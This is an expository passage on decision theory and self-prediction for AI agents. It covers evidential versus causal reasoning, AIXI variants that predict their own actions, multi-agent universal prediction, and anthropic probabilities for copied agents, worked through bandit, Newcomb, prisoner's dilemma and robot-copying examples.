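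Bad results don't always correct the delusion. In another example, the best of five levers pays with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The expert pulls the best lever 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose the model pulls the third lever and it doesn't pay. This failure is three times as likely if the third lever isn't the best. But if the model treats its own pull as the expert's, it also counts the pull as evidence, and the expert is six times as likely to pull the third lever if it is the best. The model's credence that the third lever is best therefore rises from 1/5 to 1/3 after a failure. If the model had treated the pull as an intervention and learned only from the failure, its credence would have fallen to 1/13.

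Ortega and colleagues ran each method three times, with twenty pulls per run. When the model treated its own pulls as evidence, it settled on a wrong lever in two of the three runs. When it treated them as interventions, it was mostly pulling the best lever by the end of every run. Six short runs prove little on their own, but the results are consistent with the calculation.

A language model can make the same mistake if it treats its own earlier sentences as though an informed person had written them. The mistake is small when the model's observations reveal the hidden cause, and it disappears if someone tells the model where the prize is. Otherwise the model needs training in which it acts and an expert then shows what they would have done in its place. Recordings of an expert's actions generally aren't enough on their own, because they don't include what the expert knew. In 2021, Ortega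 and colleagues considered learning from recordings an open problem.

### Two ways to value an action

An agent that plans can use either probability. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, write the value of an action under a policy π as

V(h, a) = Σₑ P(e) [r(e) + V(h a e)],

where r(e) is the reward in percept e, and V(h a e) is the value of continuing with π. Evidential decision theory sets P(e) = μ(e | h, a), so the agent takes its own action as evidence about the hidden state. Causal decision theory sets P(e) = μ(e | h, do(a)), so it doesn't. Here μ is the agent's own model, which they assume to be accurate.

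In one example, a parasite makes people want to pet cats. Half of all people have it. Infected people pet a kitten 80% of the time and healthy people 20% of the time. Petting has utility 1, and having the parasite has utility −10. An evidential agent puts the probability of infection at 0.8 if it pets the kitten and 0.2 if it doesn't, so it values petting at −7 and leaving the kitten alone at −2. A causal agent keeps the probability at 0.5 either way, so it values petting at −4 and leaving the kitten alone at −5, and it pets the kitten. The causal agent's choice seems right, because petting the kitten doesn't affect whether the agent is infected.

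The evidential agent does better in Newcomb's problem. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box if it predicted that the player would take only that box, and has left the box empty otherwise. The player may also take an open box containing $1,000. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the evidential agent values taking one box at $990,000 and taking both at $11,000. A causal agent that thinks the closed box is equally likely to be full or empty values these choices at $500,000 and $501,000, so it takes both. Everitt and colleagues judge a theory by how well off its followers end up, and by that standard each theory fails one of the two problems.

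*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) uses a separate symbol for the probabilities of an outside observer, who relies on objective information such as the predictor's past record. An observer who learns that a player took one box should be 99% confident that the box is full. Defenders of the causal theory can accept this and deny only that the player should use this number when choosing.

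The causal agent's choice also depends on how its model divides uncertainty between ignorance and chance. Everitt and colleagues show that one can remove the hidden state from any model without changing the probability of any history of actions and percepts. In the kitten example, the new model has no pre-existing infection. Illness follows with probability 0.8 if the agent pets the kitten and 0.2 if it leaves the kitten alone. The evidential agent's values stay the same, but the causal agent now leaves the kitten alone too.

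Data on people who choose for themselves whether to pet kittens cannot distinguish these two models. An experiment that assigned petting by coin toss could, because under the original model those who petted kittens and those who didn't would fall ill equally often. Until someone runs it, what a causal agent should do depends on whether the 0.8 reflects ignorance of something already settled or a chance that the action creates. Everitt and colleagues say that the modeller has to decide which it is, and that no general principle for deciding is known.

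When a problem has several steps, an evidential agent must also decide whether to treat only its next action as evidence or its whole plan. In a longer version of the kitten problem, the agent can first pay a doctor to remove the parasite. An agent that considers only its next action sees the doctor, but one that considers its whole plan doesn't, because it plans to leave any kitten alone and takes this as evidence that it is healthy itself. This disagreement depends on a pointless action that the plan in the worked example includes after the agent has already fallen ill. Without that action, both agents would see the doctor.

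### A prior that includes the agent's actions

AIXI's universal prior assigns probabilities to environments that receive actions and return percepts. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a video game player who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe that the game is simulating them. When we study the world, however, we find our own brains in it, subject to the same laws as everything else, which would be a coincidence under a prior over environments alone.

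The most direct alternative is to apply the universal mixture to the whole history. Each hypothesis ν then predicts the agent's actions as well as its percepts, and an agent called joint AIXI plans with the resulting probabilities ξ(e | h, a). The two agents update their weights differently:

AIXI: new w(ν) ∝ old w(ν) × ν(e | h, a)

Joint AIXI: new w(ν) ∝ old w(ν) × ν(a | h) × ν(e | h, a)

The extra factor gives more weight to hypotheses that better predict the agent's actions. Suppose both agents consider only two hypotheses, that the machine is loose and that it is tight, and joint AIXI's hypotheses also assume that the agent has the casino employee's habits. AIXI then assigns probability 0.825 to getting a coin from its own pull, and joint AIXI assigns 0.9. Joint AIXI is therefore an evidential agent, because it treats its next action as evidence about the machine.

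The agent's own choices also make its class of hypotheses misspecified. These choices are harder to compute than anything in the class, so no hypothesis in it describes the true history, however simple the rest of the world is. Wyeth and Hutter therefore ask what the agent can still learn about percepts if its actions are as unhelpful as possible.

Their negative result adapts the earlier one about sequences in which every second bit copies the bit before it. In an environment that returns each action as the next percept, there is an infinite series of actions on which the total probability that joint AIXI assigns to the percepts goes to zero. AIXI, by contrast, always assigns the percepts at least some fixed positive probability, because its mixture includes this environment as a hypothesis.

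The positive result comes from rescaling the mixture so that no probability is missing. The rescaled mixture learns to predict the percepts of every deterministic environment that runs forever, whatever the actions are. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to stochastic environments, but nobody has settled the question. It is also unknown how much the negative result matters in practice, because the actions it depends on follow no computable pattern and joint AIXI might never choose them.

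Wyeth and Hutter also describe a compromise in which hypotheses still cover actions but gain or lose weight based only on how well they predict percepts. For any sequence of actions, this mixture gives the percepts at least a fixed fraction of the probability that AIXI's mixture gives them, so the negative result does not apply to it.

### Agents that predict themselves and each other

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* uses the same kind of joint prediction for worlds with several learning agents. In this paper, a "universe" is a hypothesis about an agent together with its environment. If the agent's prior gives some weight to the true universe, its predictions converge to the true probabilities of both its percepts and its own actions.

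The paper remarks that a true universe is a subtler notion than a true environment. A true environment μ does not depend on the agent's prior, but the true universe includes the agent's policy, which does. A designer who changes the prior therefore also changes what the agent has to predict. There is still a fact about how likely the agent is to pull the lever, and an observer can be wrong about it, but this fact depends on what the agent believes.

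Self-prediction matters most when agents resemble each other. Suppose an agent plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma against a program that may be its copy. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets nothing. Let c be the agent's credence that the other program will make the same choice as it does, whichever choice that is. An evidential agent values cooperating at 2c and defecting at

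c + 3(1 − c) = 3 − 2c,

so it cooperates if c is above 3/4. A causal agent holds its credence about the other program fixed. Defecting then always gains it exactly 1, so it defects even against a perfect copy.

A universal prior gives agents a reason to expect similarities between agents. Suppose two agents run the same 1,000-bit program. A description of the whole universe needs to contain that program only once, so the universe gets far more weight than if the prior treated the agents as unrelated and counted the program's length twice. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that beliefs about the agent's policy and beliefs about its environment are never independent, whichever universal machine defines the prior.

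The paper concludes that an agent inside its world should treat its actions as evidence, and that treating them as interventions would be artificial. This seems to conflict with the work of Ortega and colleagues, in which a model goes wrong by treating its actions as evidence. But that model describes the actions of an expert, whose choice of box depended on where the prize was. The imitator's choice doesn't depend on that, so the correlation the model learned doesn't hold for the imitator. When two copies of a program choose alike, the correlation does hold for the agent's own choices. An agent can safely take its action as evidence if the correlation in its model holds for the way it is choosing now, which may be hard to check.

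The theory also needs strong assumptions. It includes the true universe among its hypotheses by letting them query an oracle, an uncomputable device that answers questions about programs that can themselves query the oracle. Random answers prevent paradoxes, but all the agents must share the same oracle. Dogmatic beliefs could also become more of a problem. An agent of this kind may believe that departing from its usual policy would itself be evidence that it lives in a universe with little reward, and so never depart from it.

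### When one agent becomes several

An agent that is a program can be copied, and it may then have several next percepts instead of one. Vanessa Kosoy models this with an anthropic Markov decision process. "Anthropic" reasoning takes into account how many observers there are and which of them one might be. Each transition in this process leads to a collection of states, one for each successor of the agent, and probabilities apply to whole collections.

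Suppose a robot enters a draw with a 1/2 chance of winning. If it wins, it has ten successors, each with the win in its memory. If it loses, it has one successor. When 1,000 robots enter, about 500 win and 500 lose, which leaves about 5,000 successors with a win in memory and 500 with a loss. The physical frequency of winning is 1/2, but 10 of every 11 successors have a win in memory.

An engineer testing the drawing machine needs a probability of 1/2, as does anyone betting on the next draw. An inspector who picks one of the 5,500 successors at random needs 10/11 as the probability that it has won. If only one robot entered, however, the inspector would be equally likely to find ten winners or one loser, and so would pick a winner with probability 1/2. The 10/11 comes from a large population, or from a decision to weight each outcome by the number of robots it contains.

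Which number the robot needs before the draw depends on its goal. Suppose it can accept a bet in which every winning successor gains one coin and every losing successor pays three. If the robot wants as many coins as possible in total, the bet is worth

1/2 × 10 − 1/2 × 3 = 3.5.

If it cares about the average successor in a large population, the bet is worth

10/11 × 1 − 1/11 × 3 ≈ 0.64.

The robot should accept in both cases. The ten successors affect the payoff in the first calculation and the probability in the second, so we can't tell from the robot's acceptance whether its credence in winning is 1/2 or 10/11. If an owner settles the bet only once per draw, however many successors there are, the bet is worth 1/2 − 3/2 = −1, and the robot should decline.

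A successor that wakes up after the draw and hasn't yet checked its memory has a harder time assigning a probability to having won. It knows that the draw was fair, which suggests 1/2, and that most robots in its position have won, which suggests 10/11. The Principal Principle doesn't obviously help, because the chance concerns only the draw, while the robot is also uncertain which successor it is, and no chance process determined that. Long-run frequencies don't settle the question either. If the draws and the copying continue, a typical robot in a large population will find wins in about 10/11 of its own record, while the drawing machine's log will show wins in about 1/2 of the draws.

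Sometimes no ordinary environment model fits the robots' records. In one of Kosoy's examples, a fair draw puts each robot in one of two states, red or blue. The robots can then choose to double either the red ones or the blue ones. If they double the red ones, 2/3 of the resulting robots remember drawing red, compared with 1/3 if they double the blue ones. The apparent probability of drawing red therefore depends on what the robots do afterwards. This violates the definition of an environment, which requires that no action affect what the agent perceived before it. A Bayesian agent that considers only ordinary environments would have no true hypothesis, even if it knew all the physics.

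Kosoy proposes an infra-Bayesian hypothesis for such cases. An imaginary opponent picks a moment and guesses the agent's policy up to that moment. The agent then experiences one history, drawn at random from the population that the guessed policy would produce. If the agent ever departs from that policy, it gets the highest possible reward from then on, so the opponent gains nothing by guessing wrong. Kosoy argues that the average robot would learn this hypothesis and do nearly as well as the hypothesis guarantees, but hadn't verified that the guarantee equals the best average reward the robots could achieve.

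According to Kosoy, the same argument works for any fixed way of weighting the robots. The share of winners is 10/11 if every successor counts fully, and 1/2 if the ten successors of a winner split one unit of weight. An agent could then do well by both standards without having to decide which number is its real probability of having won.
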